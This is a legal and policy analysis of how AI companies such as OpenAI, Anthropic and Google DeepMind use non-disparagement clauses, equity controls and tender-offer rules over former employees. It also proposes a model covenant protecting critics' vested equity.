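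Reliance has two weaknesses as a protection for critics. First, a critic must show that the company's promise influenced her, which is difficult if she would have spoken anyway. Kokotajlo could not have argued that OpenAI's memo influenced his refusal to sign, because he refused before OpenAI sent it. Second, she is protected only once she has acted on the promise. When she is deciding whether to give an interview, she can at most predict what a court or arbitrator would later decide.

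A signed amendment changes the contract itself, and the company cannot reverse it alone. A change to a contract generally needs consideration, though the sum can be nominal. Under English law, the parties can avoid this requirement by using a deed, a more formal kind of signed document. California lets a person give up claims in writing without receiving anything in return. That rule could hurt an employee who signed OpenAI's exit release, but it should also help her. OpenAI chose California law for the release, so a short signed letter freeing her from the non-disparagement clause should end the duty permanently. OpenAI's memo might count as such a letter, but "will not enforce" sounds more like a waiver, and she would have to pay a lawyer to argue the point.

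### Anthropic's written commitment

Anthropic made its promise about speech in the summer of 2024, when people began asking online about its agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. But it had included such terms in severance agreements by default and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the existing ones against anyone raising safety concerns. Like OpenAI, Anthropic kept its mutual agreements in place.

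McCandlish also wrote that some of the agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could say they had signed one. A former employee disputed this, replying that the agreement expressly forbade any mention of its existence, and added that Anthropic had since lifted all of it.

By October 2024, Anthropic had moved the promise into a formal document, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic would not bind current, former or prospective staff to any non-disparagement terms that "could impede or discourage" public warnings about the safety of its work. Any non-disparagement clause it did offer would have to allow such warnings and let people disclose that the clause existed. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, keeps the commitment word for word.

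The wording improves on OpenAI's because a clause breaches the commitment if it could discourage someone from speaking, even if nobody has been punished. The permission to disclose also deals with the secrecy that helped OpenAI's practice last for years.

However, the commitment protects only "safety concerns", and a former employee who accused Anthropic of misleading its customers might or might not be raising one. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of Anthropic's staff, makes judgement calls about how to interpret it. The commitment also does not cover equity, so it would not stop the company from excluding a critic from a share sale, although that matters less now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly.

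Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. Employees have no vote. In 2024 Anthropic promised to publish each new version before it took effect. The current text allows it to publish on the effective date, so a former employee might not learn that the commitment had been removed until the day the removal took effect.

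Anthropic changes this policy often. Its list of versions (Anthropic, 2026) showed eight by late May 2026, and version 3.4 made nine. The commitment on speech survived every revision after October 2024, including the complete rewrite of February 2026. But that rewrite removed a more famous commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic explains in the rewritten policy that it can no longer promise to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do. It made the change openly and gave reasons that one may find persuasive. The change still matters to anyone relying on the sentence about non-disparagement, because it shows that the company can drop even a prominent public commitment through the ordinary procedure for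 amending the document.

A former employee could try to bring a claim based on her reliance on the commitment. The words "we will not impose" would support her claim, but Anthropic also describes the whole policy as "voluntary" and as a "living document", which would help the company's defense.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

The dispute at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, lets us consider what an assurance is worth separately from equity, because press accounts do not connect the dispute with equity. Google's parent company is publicly traded, so people who leave can generally sell their vested shares without anyone's permission.

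IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes how the protest began. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist in Britain, had signed a confidentiality agreement in 2024 that, in his words, "forbids any criticism forever". He says he raised it in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and nothing changed. He resigned in October over Google's military work and published the clause on 21 October. The same day, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had also resigned over military work, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. Other British staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause.

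On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had "recently" updated its terms for new hires and removed the part of the clause that applied after employment. The new terms apparently still bar new hires from disparaging Google while they work there.

People who joined before the change have the executive's assurance, but their contracts have not been amended. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that staff want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts too. Google did not say whether it would. *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, supports the staff's position because saying that the company does not intend to use a term is different from deleting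 it.

The clause could deter criticism even if Google never uses it, though Google could argue that the harm would be small, especially as British law already voids such a term where it would block a protected disclosure. Much criticism would not qualify as a protected disclosure, and most people cannot tell in advance whether theirs does. One employee doubted that the clause was enforceable and thought that, if it wasn't, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". That may be unfair to whoever drafted it, since companies copy standard terms without much thought. But an innocent reason for keeping the clause is harder to find once the company has said it will not use it.

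One possible reason is that amending many individual contracts takes time. Google could probably avoid most of that work by signing a single deed that released every current and former employee in Britain from the part of the clause that applies after they leave. Spider's Web also notes, in the companies' favour, that an employee who criticises an employer may misjudge the risks or lack the full business context. A company can answer a mistaken critic in public, though, and its confidentiality agreements would remain in force.

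### When a promise is worth having

The best argument for promises is that companies can make them quickly. OpenAI made its promise six days after the first report, and Google made its promise nine days after the BBC interview. Amending every contract would have taken longer, and passing a statute far longer. A former employee with a journalist waiting may benefit more from an imperfect promise that week than from a perfect covenant a year later.

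Companies also have a reputational reason to keep these promises, even without a court. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, who talk to one another and can read the same reports. If OpenAI cancelled a critic's units after the memo, the story would be worse than the one in 2024, and candidates with competing offers would hear about it. OpenAI says it has never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which fits this argument. But this is weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI says it cancelled none before the memo either, when most departing employees seem to have signed and there was little criticism to punish.

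Concern for its reputation deters a company from breaking its promise only if outsiders could see the breach. If the company cancelled a critic's units, she would know at once and could say so, but the company could much more easily disguise excluding her from a tender offer.

Promises also depend on the people who made them. A new chief executive or a buyer of the company may not be embarrassed to abandon a predecessor's memo, and a company short of money may accept bad press. The old contract would still give them the powers the company had promised not to use. An employee who joins today and wants to speak in 2031 therefore has good reason to ask for the promise to be written into the documents that govern her equity.

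## Covenants in equity plans and charters

An employee who wants a stronger commitment than a memo can ask for a covenant, a binding promise written into a contract, equity plan or charter. The equity plan sets a company's general rules for granting shares or units, and employees usually sign a separate agreement for each grant. The charter, also called the certificate of incorporation, takes precedence over a corporation's other internal documents. A covenant in either document can bind managers who had no part in making it.

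No AI company appears to have adopted a covenant that stops it from using vested equity against critics, and nobody appears to have published a full draft of one. In the closest proposal, a June 2024 open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies not to retaliate against criticism about risks by interfering with anyone's vested economic benefits. That wording seems broad enough to cover tender offers as well as cancellation, but it is a principle and not a contract term.

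### A model covenant

The clause below is an illustration, not the text of any company's plan. A real clause would also need exceptions for misconduct, such as stealing trade secrets. "Holder" means anyone who earned the equity by working for the company.

> 1. "Vested Equity" means every share, unit or other right for which the Holder has completed the required service, even if another condition remains, and whatever the Holder receives in exchange for it.
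> 2. The Company will not cancel or redeem Vested Equity, refuse consent to its transfer, or give the Holder worse access to sales or donation rounds than other holders, because of anything the Holder has said or has refused to promise not to say. If the Holder has criticised the Company, the Company must prove that it had another reason.
> 3. The Holder keeps Vested Equity on leaving without signing a release or any other document.
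> 4. The Company cannot amend these rights to a Holder's disadvantage unless that Holder consents in a signed document that deals with nothing else.
> 5. Former employees are parties to this clause and may sue under it, even if the Company has already taken their equity.
> 6. If the Company breaks this clause, it pays the Holder's losses, with interest and reasonable legal fees. If it kept the Holder out of a sale, the Holder may, in place of those losses, require the Company to buy what the Holder could have sold, at the price other sellers received plus interest.

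Paragraph 1 defines vesting by length of service alone because private companies often issue restricted stock units that vest fully only when the company is sold or goes public. This spares staff a tax bill on shares they cannot yet sell. Under such a plan, someone with four years' service may have no "vested" units, so a covenant that used the plan's definition would give them no protection until a sale or listing. The end of paragraph 1 covers successor securities. If OpenAI's 2024 promise had included the same words, it would clearly have still applied to holders after their units were converted.

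Paragraph 2 covers all six powers that a private company can hold over a former employee, not only cancellation. It also protects someone who has not criticised anyone but refuses to promise not to, as Kokotajlo did when he declined to sign. The second sentence requires the company to prove its reason because it has the emails and the list of who was allowed to sell, while the former employee has only her own rejected sale order.

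Paragraph 3 removes the term in the Aestas agreement that led to the controversy at OpenAI. A company can still offer severance pay in exchange for a release of legal claims, but it can't offer equity the employee has already earned.

Equity plans commonly let the board amend them at any time but bar amendments that materially impair existing awards without the holder's consent. This gives holders some protection, but the company may get to decide what counts as material, and some agreements let a majority of holders consent on behalf of everyone. Paragraph 4 requires the signature of the person who would lose something. It also requires a separate document, because an employee could easily overlook a consent placed in section 19 of a 25-section exit release.

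Without paragraph 5, a company could argue that a plan for employees gives no rights to people who have left, or that a former employee's claim ended when the company took her shares. In *Urdan v. WR Capital Partners* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court held that stockholders who had sold their shares could no longer sue over the earlier dilution of those shares, because that claim had passed to the buyer. A claim that the company broke a personal promise does not pass with the shares, and paragraph 5 makes this explicit.

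The last paragraph matters because ordinary damages can be close to nothing. Suppose the company wrongly keeps the hypothetical holder of 10,000 units out of a sale in which she could have sold 2,000 of them at $300. Two years later she still has the units and the price is again $300, so a court might find that she lost only the use of $600,000 for two years. At 8% simple interest that is $96,000, and a contested case could cost her more than that in legal fees. Under paragraph 6, she could instead make the company pay $600,000 for the units, the $96,000 in interest, and her legal fees. If the price had fallen to $200, she would receive $200,000 more for the units than they were then worth.

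### How a company could get around it

A company could most easily get around the clause through the plan administrator, the board, committee or officer that interprets and applies the plan. Plans usually make the administrator's interpretations final. The administrator could decide that a lower cap for former employees is not "worse access", or that the company has proved a budgetary reason, and a court might then refuse to decide the question for itself. In *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma*, the Court of Chancery left a dispute over stock options to the company's committee because the option agreement gave the committee final authority to interpret it.

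Having independent directors administer the equity plan would help a little. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records the terms on which California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, provides for a compensation committee made up only of independent directors. Such a committee would be more independent of the executives whom a critic has embarrassed, but it would still act for the company she is in dispute with. It would be better to add a sentence to the covenant stating that a court decides whether the company has complied and owes no deference to the plan's administrator, whatever the rest of the plan provides.

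A second route is a later agreement, in which the company offers a departing employee $50,000 in severance for a promise of silence and, on a separate page, her consent to give up the covenant. She receives new money and signs the single-purpose document that paragraph 4 requires. Stricter wording would not help much, because the parties to a contract can generally agree to undo it. Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, wrote in 1919 that even a clause forbidding changes can be changed like any other.

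How bad this is depends on what the covenant is for. An employee who sells her silence for $50,000 when her $3 million of equity is safe chooses much more freely than one who signs to avoid losing the $3 million. But her freer choice will not reassure someone who thinks the public has its own interest in hearing about dangerous products. The company could at least pay for a lawyer and give her a month to decide. Ruling out the exchange altogether requires a statute that no contract can waive, or a third party whose consent is also necessary.

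A ban on amendments does not necessarily prevent a merger that eliminates the covenant. In a merger, shares in the old company turn into whatever the merger agreement provides, such as cash or shares in the buyer. Delaware courts generally apply the rules on mergers even if the merger has the same effect as an amendment. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), holders of preferred stock argued that they were entitled to vote on a merger that changed their rights, and lost. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), other preferred holders won because their charter required their vote on harmful changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

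OpenAI already uses this wording to protect the nonprofit foundation that controls it. The California Attorney General records that the foundation must approve certain changes that disproportionately harm its special shares, "including by way of merger or otherwise". An employee covenant needs the same words in paragraph 4, and it must bar the company from completing a merger until the buyer has taken on the covenant in writing. It should also mention conversions, in which a company becomes a different kind of legal entity.

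A buyer that pays cash for all the equity solves the employee's liquidity problem, but it may require her to sign a form before it pays her. In *Cigna v. Audax* (2014), the buyer required stockholders to sign a form containing a release of claims before it paid for their shares, and one stockholder refused. The Court of Chancery would not enforce the release because the merger had already entitled stockholders to the money and the buyer gave them nothing more for signing. A release in the merger agreement itself is more likely to be enforced, so paragraph 3 remains useful after the sale.

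The company can also leave the old plan untouched and make all future grants under a substitute plan without the covenant. This changes no existing rights, so it requires no one's consent. New recruits would have no protection, and after a few years even long-serving staff might hold mostly unprotected equity. The company could speed this up by offering a generous new grant to anyone who agrees to move old units into the new plan. The model clause does not prevent the use of a substitute plan, because it applies only to the plan that contains it.

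### What the charter adds

A charter could forbid the corporation to grant equity under any current or future plan that lacks the covenant, and Delaware courts generally treat a corporate act that violates the charter as void. The charter is also a public filing, so a recruit, a journalist or a competitor's recruiter can check whether it still contains the covenant.

The charter may also be a better place for the terms on legal fees. Section 1717 of California's Civil Code treats a contract that awards legal fees to only one side as awarding them to whichever side wins. A former employee who sued under the model clause and lost might therefore owe the company's fees, a risk that would deter many people from suing. Since 2015, Delaware has barred charters from making stockholders pay a corporation's legal fees in disputes about its internal affairs. A charter covenant could make the company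 pay a former employee's fees if she won without making her liable for its fees if she lost, at least if the court treated her claim as one about internal affairs.

However, employees cannot rely on a charter staying the same. Section 242 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a corporation amend its charter if the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it. Permitted changes include cancelling stock and stockholders' rights. At a private AI company, founders and investors will usually hold that majority.

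The main protection for a minority is the class vote in section 242(b)(2). Corporations can divide their stock into classes with different rights. If an amendment would change the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of one class in a way that harms it, a majority of that class must separately approve the change, even if its shares ordinarily carry no vote. If the amendment harms only one series within a class, only that series gets the separate vote.

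Delaware courts read this protection narrowly. In 2022 Fox, the media company, and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, amended their charters to shield their officers from damages for carelessness. Holders of non-voting shares argued that stockholders have three basic powers, to vote, sell and sue, and that the amendments had weakened the third without their approval. Chief Justice Seitz (2024), in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*, ruled against them, holding that a class vote protects only the class rights expressed in the charter, including those that Delaware's corporation statute writes into every charter, and not everything that comes with owning stock.

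An employee covenant that appears only in an equity plan therefore carries no class vote. To secure one, the drafter has to put the covenant in the charter and describe it as a right of the employees' own class or series. Even then, some changes that hurt employees would not require their separate approval. Seitz relied on a 1942 case, *Dickey Clay*, in which a company increased the number of shares in a class that ranked ahead of the common stock for dividends. Most of the common stockholders voted against the change, but they had no right to a separate vote, because it worsened their position relative to the other class without altering their own rights. By the same reasoning, a company might create a new class with the right to sell first in every tender offer, and employees could rank behind it without losing any right that a class vote protects.

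A class vote also helps only those who hold enough of the class. Suppose a company that wants to weaken the covenant has 100 million common shares. Current employees hold 11 million, former employees hold 4 million, and founders and investors hold the rest.

| Who must approve | Votes needed | Can all employees together block it? | Can former employees alone block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all common stock | Just over 50 million | No | No |
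| Majority of a separate employee class | Just over 7.5 million | Yes | No |
| 80% of a separate employee class | 12 million | Yes | Yes |
| Each affected holder | Her own signature | Each can refuse for herself | Each can refuse for herself |

In the first row, the employees share a class with investors and their 15% makes no difference. A separate class fixes that, but current employees can still outvote former ones. Current employees may want to please the company, or may resent a former colleague whose articles have lowered the value of their shares. The 80% rule protects former employees as long as they hold more than a fifth of the class, but the company could dilute them with new grants to current staff. Section 242(b)(4) gives the rule itself some protection, because a corporation can remove a supermajority requirement only by the same supermajority vote.

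The hypothetical holder's 10,000 shares are 0.01% of the common stock. No voting rule gives her much influence on her own, so the model clause relies on individual consent.

Anthropic has shown that a company can create a share class for its employees. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to go public, describes Class E shares for employees other than the co-founders. These shares carry votes on "certain limited matters" and have no economic rights. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried an earlier report that the employees' votes would break ties on some corporate issues. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers the class more important. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he writes that the founders can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the employees join them.

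Class E gives employees a say in how the company is governed, but it does not hold their wealth. The shares that trade on the Nasdaq are Class A, so employees who sell there hold the same class as public investors. All Class A holders together have 49.9% of the votes on general matters, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, and a single share controlled by the founders has the rest. Class E may not be permanent. If, for 90 consecutive days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds the founders' share, a 450-day transition begins. Anthropic then redeems the Class E shares for nothing, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A company that attached an equity covenant to such a class would need to make the covenant outlast it.

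### Restrictions added after the shares exist

Section 202 of the Delaware Code does let each stockholder refuse new restrictions on the transfer of shares she already owns. A restriction may come from the charter, the bylaws or an agreement, but it does not bind securities issued before it was adopted unless their holder is party to an agreement or voted for the restriction. These restrictions include a duty to sell shares back to the corporation. If a company's stockholders voted next year to let it buy out any holder who criticises it, a former employee who already had her shares and voted no would not have to sell.

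In 2017 the Court of Chancery applied the section to a case that somewhat resembles the OpenAI dispute. After Henry, a stockholder in a company called Phixios, lost his job there, the company tried to revoke his shares for conduct that was competitive or "otherwise harmful" to it, according to the law firm Chapman. Those words could easily cover public criticism. The restriction did not appear on Henry's share certificate, and he did not know of it when he acquired the shares. Phixios later gave him the stockholder agreement, but he never agreed to it. A&O Shearman reports that the court found the revocation ineffective because learning of a restriction after acquiring shares is not enough to bind the holder.

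Henry benefited from the company's carelessness, but a careful company attaches its restrictions before it issues any shares. Open Casebook notes that such restrictions, including automatic sales, are common at private companies. Notice is also easy to give, since the Delaware Code lets a company give it electronically within a reasonable time after issuing shares without paper certificates. Most employees of AI companies will have accepted a consent requirement when they accepted their equity, and section 202 does not stop the company from using that requirement in a new way.

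The section has other gaps. If an employee holds restricted stock units, a restriction that the company adopts before it delivers the shares may well bind her. Shares created in a merger are new securities and may carry new restrictions. The section covers corporations, so it did not directly protect OpenAI's staff when they held their units through limited liability companies. Leaving a critic out of a tender offer probably isn't a transfer restriction, since the company has only declined to bring her a buyer and she remains as free to sell as before.

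Some equity holders may also be unable to enforce a covenant in a charter. A charter is in effect a contract between a corporation and its stockholders, and someone who holds undelivered units, or an interest in a separate holding company, is not a stockholder of the corporation. The safest arrangement repeats the covenant in the charter, the plan and each grant agreement, with a signature from every company that has power over the equity.

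### Outside locks

A company could reduce the risk that a class is outvoted, or that an employee signs the covenant away under pressure, by giving an outsider a right of consent. Even if the employee agreed to weaken the covenant, the change would not take effect until the outsider also agreed.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could hold a veto over changes to an employee covenant. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent group of "financially disinterested trustees" who can elect and remove a majority of the company's board. Trustees with no shares have less reason than investors to resent a critic who moves the share price. The veto would be a small extension of their role, though nobody appears to have proposed it.

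The trustees would still be an imperfect safeguard. They are meant to protect the company's public mission, and they might sincerely decide that a particular critic was damaging it. Employees would have no obvious way to make them refuse consent. The trust could also lose its powers. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has planned for the disappearance of the shares through which the trust acts, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". A covenant that depended on the trust's consent would therefore need to name a successor to the trust.

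A single independent director would be a simpler but weaker choice. Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, not to one former employee. Whoever appoints a director can also usually choose a more compliant successor. At OpenAI, the foundation's board appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.

The covenant could require the foundation's consent to any change. The foundation already has a right to approve changes to OpenAI's stated mission, sales of the business and several other matters, so this right would be easy to add. But the foundation's independence from the company is limited. The California Attorney General obtained a commitment that, within a year, at least one foundation director besides the chair of the safety committee would serve only on the foundation's board. That commitment would be unnecessary if the two boards were already largely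 separate. When many of the same people sit on both, the foundation's consent adds little to the company board's own approval.

The October 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general does not address employees' equity or what employees may say, although they signed it 17 months after the exit papers became public. In the closest provision, OpenAI agreed that its corporation's charter would require the board to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. A former safety researcher might argue that retaliation against her raises a safety issue, but that argument would be a stretch. She also could not enforce the memorandum herself, because only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to it.

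The memorandum is more useful as a model. OpenAI's foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control, and the notice counts only if it includes all material facts. The attorney general may hire experts at the foundation's expense. Disputes go to a public court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. A paragraph added to the memorandum could require the same notice before OpenAI weakens a covenant on vested equity.

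Such a paragraph would cause a delay and create an informed opponent, but it would not give that opponent a veto. If OpenAI went ahead, the attorney general would have to find a legal ground to stop it and decide that the case was worth bringing, and a successor with other priorities might decide that it was not. California also had unusual leverage in 2025, because OpenAI wanted an assurance that the state would not object to its restructuring, and because the attorney general supervises charitable assets like those of OpenAI's foundation. A state would have much less leverage over an AI company without a charitable parent.

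### Companies' objections

Companies would probably object first that a covenant removes flexibility. They cannot foresee every change in the law or every demand from a future buyer, and a company with thousands of former employees cannot collect a signature from each of them whenever it corrects its plan. The signature problem is manageable because paragraph 4 applies only to amendments that reduce the protected rights, and a holder who refuses does not block the amendment for anyone else. The company can still fix its plan, with the inconvenience of keeping a few people on the old terms.

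The covenant also leaves companies free to limit sales. In 2025 Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, with a cap of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. On those facts, the sale would have complied with the model clause, because none of its limits depended on what anyone had said. Companies do lose some flexibility, because they can't reliably promise not to punish critics through their equity while keeping the option to do so.

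A covenant that made restricted stock units impossible to lose might bring forward the tax on them. Employees whose units depend on a listing generally owe no tax until the listing, partly because they could still lose the units. They could still lose them under the model clause, because the units would lapse if the listing never came. Under American tax regulations, the risk of forfeiting property for committing a crime or being dismissed for cause is not enough on its own to postpone tax, so the tax treatment probably does not depend on a small risk of losing units for criticism. Changes to existing stock options need more care, because some changes count as a new grant. A cautious company could begin with new grants and take advice on the old ones.

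The accounting objection is stronger, but it concerns only the duty to buy in paragraph 6. If employees can require a company to buy their shares, accounting rules may make it record the shares as a debt and revalue them as the price moves. This could noticeably change the accounts of a company that pays its staff as heavily in stock as OpenAI does. The company can tell its auditors that the duty arises only if it breaks its own promise, and that it controls whether that happens. If the auditors are not persuaded, the company could replace the duty to buy with a fixed payment for each sale the holder missed, which would give her some compensation but leave her still waiting to sell.

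Investors may also have to agree, because at private companies they usually hold preferred stock with a right to approve charter amendments and many share repurchases. They could reasonably fear that protected critics will lower the company's value. But the covenant costs them nothing directly as long as the company complies with it, and anyone about to put billions of dollars into an AI developer has some interest in hearing what its former safety staff think. The practical time to ask is during a funding round, when lawyers are often rewriting the charter anyway and new investors have not yet paid. Staff also have the most bargaining power then, because investors are paying largely for a team that might otherwise leave.

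## Who decides who may sell in a tender offer

A covenant can forbid a private AI company from giving its critics worse access to share sales, but the company normally still decides who may sell in each sale and how much. OpenAI has run tender offers since 2021 under rules it has changed more than once, and its record shows which decisions are left to the company.

### From the buyer to the payment

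A private tender offer usually goes through seven steps. The examples come from OpenAI's December 2024 share sale to the investor SoftBank, as described in Goldman's *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (2024).

1. Buyer. The company finds an investor or approves one, so the sale goes ahead only if the company wants it to.
2. Price. The company and the buyer agree on one price for everyone. SoftBank's price matched the $157 billion valuation that OpenAI had reached in a funding round two months earlier.
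3. Record date. The company picks the day on which it counts each person's holdings and notes whether she still works there. A researcher who resigns the week before may count as a former employee for that sale.
4. Eligibility. The company writes the rule on who may sell, such as the two-year requirement in the SoftBank sale.
5. Individual cap. The company sets the most that any one person may sell, which was $10 million.
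6. Cutback. If holders offer more than the buyer will take, the company's rules determine whose orders shrink.
7. Settlement. Sellers sign transfer papers, the buyer pays and the company records the new owner. The company usually has a hand in drafting the papers, and it can add a release of legal claims that sellers must accept before they get their money.

The buyer cares about the price and the total purchased, but has little reason to care which employees sell, because one person's units are the same as another's. The company therefore meets little resistance when it sets the record date, eligibility rules, caps and cutbacks, the terms it could most easily use to disadvantage a critic. For the same reason, an outsider could take over those decisions with almost no harm to the buyer.

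### OpenAI's changing rules

OpenAI held its first three tender offers between mid-2021 and March 2024, according to internal documents described in CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). The Information reported that an early offer, which valued OpenAI at about $27 billion, let some of its roughly 400 employees sell.

Former employees typically could sell only months after current staff had. In at least two of the sales, they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. At a steady price, a former employee with $10 million of vested units would have needed five sales to sell what a current employee could sell in one, and OpenAI planned only about one sale a year. People who had joined a competitor could not take part in the tender offer and had to sell through separate "direct secondary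 transactions" with OpenAI or investors it had approved.

OpenAI's exit papers added a condition that the company could have used more directly against a critic. To take part in future sales, a former employee had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". In late May 2024, one former employee asked the company whether, and under what circumstances, it would exclude anyone from tender offers. He had not received an answer when CNBC published its report on 11 June. OpenAI's assurance that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price did not settle who was eligible, how much they could sell or when.

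Later that month OpenAI changed its rules. Newsio reports that all sellers would have the same limit and that former employees working at competitors would join the same tender offer as other former employees. Current staff's only remaining advantage was priority if sales were cut back. The reported changes did not remove the condition about company policies.

The SoftBank sale followed the new rules and added a guarantee. If holders offered more stock than SoftBank would buy, current staff would have priority, but each former employee could still sell at least $2 million, the same amount as the old maximum. Holders had $2 billion of eligible stock, $400 million more than SoftBank would buy, so if they had offered all of it, only former staff would have had their sales reduced. Goldman noted that Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to found its competitor Anthropic,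 seemed to qualify.

The cap rose to $30 million for the sale that closed in October 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures repeated in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. About 600 people sold, and roughly 75 of them reached the cap. Those 75 would have received about $2.25 billion, a third of the $6.6 billion total. OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, but only about two-thirds of that amount was sold (Newsio, 2025), so OpenAI probably never had to apply the priority for current staff.

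Published accounts of that sale disagree about who could take part. Fortune reported that sellers needed at least two years at the company, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025) said they needed to have held their shares for two years. Someone who left after 18 months and has held her units for three years would meet the second requirement but not the first. Reporters relying on anonymous sources may have blurred the detail, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the rule, so a former employee who wants to plan ahead has to ask the company.

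OpenAI has opened donation rounds less often than tender offers. According to The Verge Today, it held them in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped. This was expensive for staff who wanted to give, because donating appreciated shares can avoid the capital gains tax due on selling them. A news summary by AllMind puts the possible benefit to the charity at up to 40%. It also reports that OpenAI justified the restriction by saying it needed to tightly control who held its shares, given its nonprofit origins. That concern is real, but OpenAI could have addressed much of it by allowing donations only to a few large charitable funds.

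In 2024 OpenAI told staff that future rounds would probably be for "active employees only". HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025) reported that donations resumed in November 2025, after a delay of about 18 months, and that former staff could also take part. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a 2026 round.

### The arithmetic of a cutback

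The rule for cutting back offers can matter more than the cap. Suppose a buyer will take $1,000 million of units, but current employees offer $900 million and former employees offer $300 million, for an excess of $200 million. Under a pro rata rule, the company cuts every offer by the same proportion. The figures below are all invented, and the last row assumes that 100 former employees offer $3 million each.

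| Cutback rule | Current staff sell | Former staff sell | Share of former staff's offers that the buyer takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | $750 million | $250 million | 83.3% |
| Current staff first | $900 million | $100 million | 33.3% |
| $2 million for each former employee, then current staff | $800 million | $200 million | 66.7% |

The hypothetical former employee who may sell 2,000 units at $300 each would offer $600,000 worth of units. She would receive $500,000 under the pro rata rule and $200,000 if current staff had priority. With a guaranteed minimum of $2 million, she would sell all the units she offered.

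Goldman reported that in the SoftBank sale, all eligible current employees could sell up to their cap and all former employees could sell at least $2 million. A company can keep both promises only if the buyer brings enough money. In the example, keeping both would cost $1.1 billion, which is more than the buyer brings, so someone would have to decide which promise to break.

Priority for current staff hurts critics as a group, since most people criticise an employer publicly only after leaving. It is a poor way to punish one person, because it treats a critic and a silent former colleague alike. The company can also reduce how much former staff sell without changing the cutback rule. If it raised the individual cap and current staff then offered $1,000 million of shares, they would use up all the buyer's money and former staff would sell nothing.

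### Why companies want to keep control

Companies arrange these sales largely to keep their staff. Fortune (2025) described the October sale as a way to help OpenAI's employees resist lavish offers from competitors. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026), published by Augment, a marketplace for private shares, treats tender offers as a form of pay and notes that Anthropic completed one in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion. Buying a former employee's shares does nothing to retain her, so if the buyer's money is limited, a company has an honest reason to put current staff first.

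OpenAI also gave practical reasons for its older rules. It let current staff sell first so that former employees would not delay the process, and so that it knew how much current staff wanted to sell before it committed to terms for anyone else. It excluded people at competitors because sellers in a tender offer receive confidential papers. In earlier sales, these papers had included detailed financial data and information about unannounced deals with Microsoft.

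These reasons depend on whether someone still works at the company or on who employs her now, so none of them requires the company to consider what she has said. OpenAI's conduct also weakens the argument about competitors. Within weeks of the first press report, it agreed to let their staff take part, and on Goldman's account it appears to have done so that December, so it must have decided that it could manage the risk.

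The retention argument also has a limit. Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps technology workers sell private shares, told CNBC that employees eventually become ex-employees, and that treating people who leave as opponents sends a signal to those who stay. A recruit who expects to lose access to share sales when she leaves should value the equity less when she joins.

Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally leave themselves a lot of discretion over their equity and that OpenAI was far from the only one to use it. That is a good reason not to assume that a company wrote a clause giving itself this discretion in order to silence anyone. But if most private companies keep the same power, a researcher cannot easily avoid it by choosing a different employer.

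### What US tender-offer law requires

Federal law regulates private tender offers lightly. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation 14E covers tender offers at both public and private companies. It has long required a buyer to keep an offer open for at least 20 business days, allow more time after a price change and pay promptly at the end. Section 14(e) of the Securities Exchange Act also forbids misleading statements and omissions in any tender offer. OpenAI may have had this section in mind when it told staff that "by law, we must share certain information with all sellers and buyers". Neither provision governs who may sell.

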